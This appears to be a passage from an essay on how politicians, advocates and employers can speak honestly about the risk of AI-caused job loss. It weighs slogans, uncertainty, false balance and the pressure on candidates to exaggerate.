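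The signatories were mostly experts and public figures, so the letter doesn't show what would move voters. It also has no probabilities and no specific remedy. The objection therefore holds against requiring every sentence to contain every item of an honest account. A slogan can leave things out as long as a person who later reads the full account would not feel tricked. By that standard, "AI may cost you your job, and you should get help if it does" is acceptable, but "AI will take 75 per cent of our jobs" is not.

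Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) quotes Korinek's argument for the letter, that "waiting for certainty means arriving too late". This fully answers people who demand proof before acting. Suppose that repairing the unemployment system costs $1 billion now and would prevent $20 billion of hardship in a severe disruption. The repair is worth making if the chance of such a disruption is above 5 per cent, and the economists' estimate for rapid progress was 14 per cent. But the calculation needs an honest probability, so it doesn't justify presenting the danger as certain. *A Vetted Solution to Potential AI Job Loss*, from the American workers' advocacy group NELP, concedes at the start that widespread job loss hasn't happened and still argues for better benefits.

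Critics are right that balance can mislead when the evidence is lopsided. A television debate between one economist who expects AI to raise unemployment substantially and one who doesn't would misrepresent the Clark Center's panel, most of whom were unsure. Hedging can also mislead if readers take "very likely" to mean something closer to even odds. An honest account should weight each view by the evidence for it. Where nearly all the evidence points one way, as it does on whether mass layoffs had arrived by late 2026, the speaker should say so without hedging.

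The objection that a lone honest speaker loses to rivals who exaggerate is harder to answer, because nobody has tested it. If two candidates both exaggerate, neither gains much, but each may fear being the only one to stop. Rules that bind everyone reduce that risk, which is one argument for making employers disclose AI's part in layoffs. Journalists could help by asking every candidate to put a number and a date on their predictions about AI, and later printing those answers beside the candidate's new ones.

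How much a speaker stands to lose by being candid also depends on whether they will face the same listeners again. The insurer's managers have to face 800 remaining handlers the next morning, and those handlers know what the software can do. A candidate speaking three weeks before an election may never have to explain her figure to anyone.
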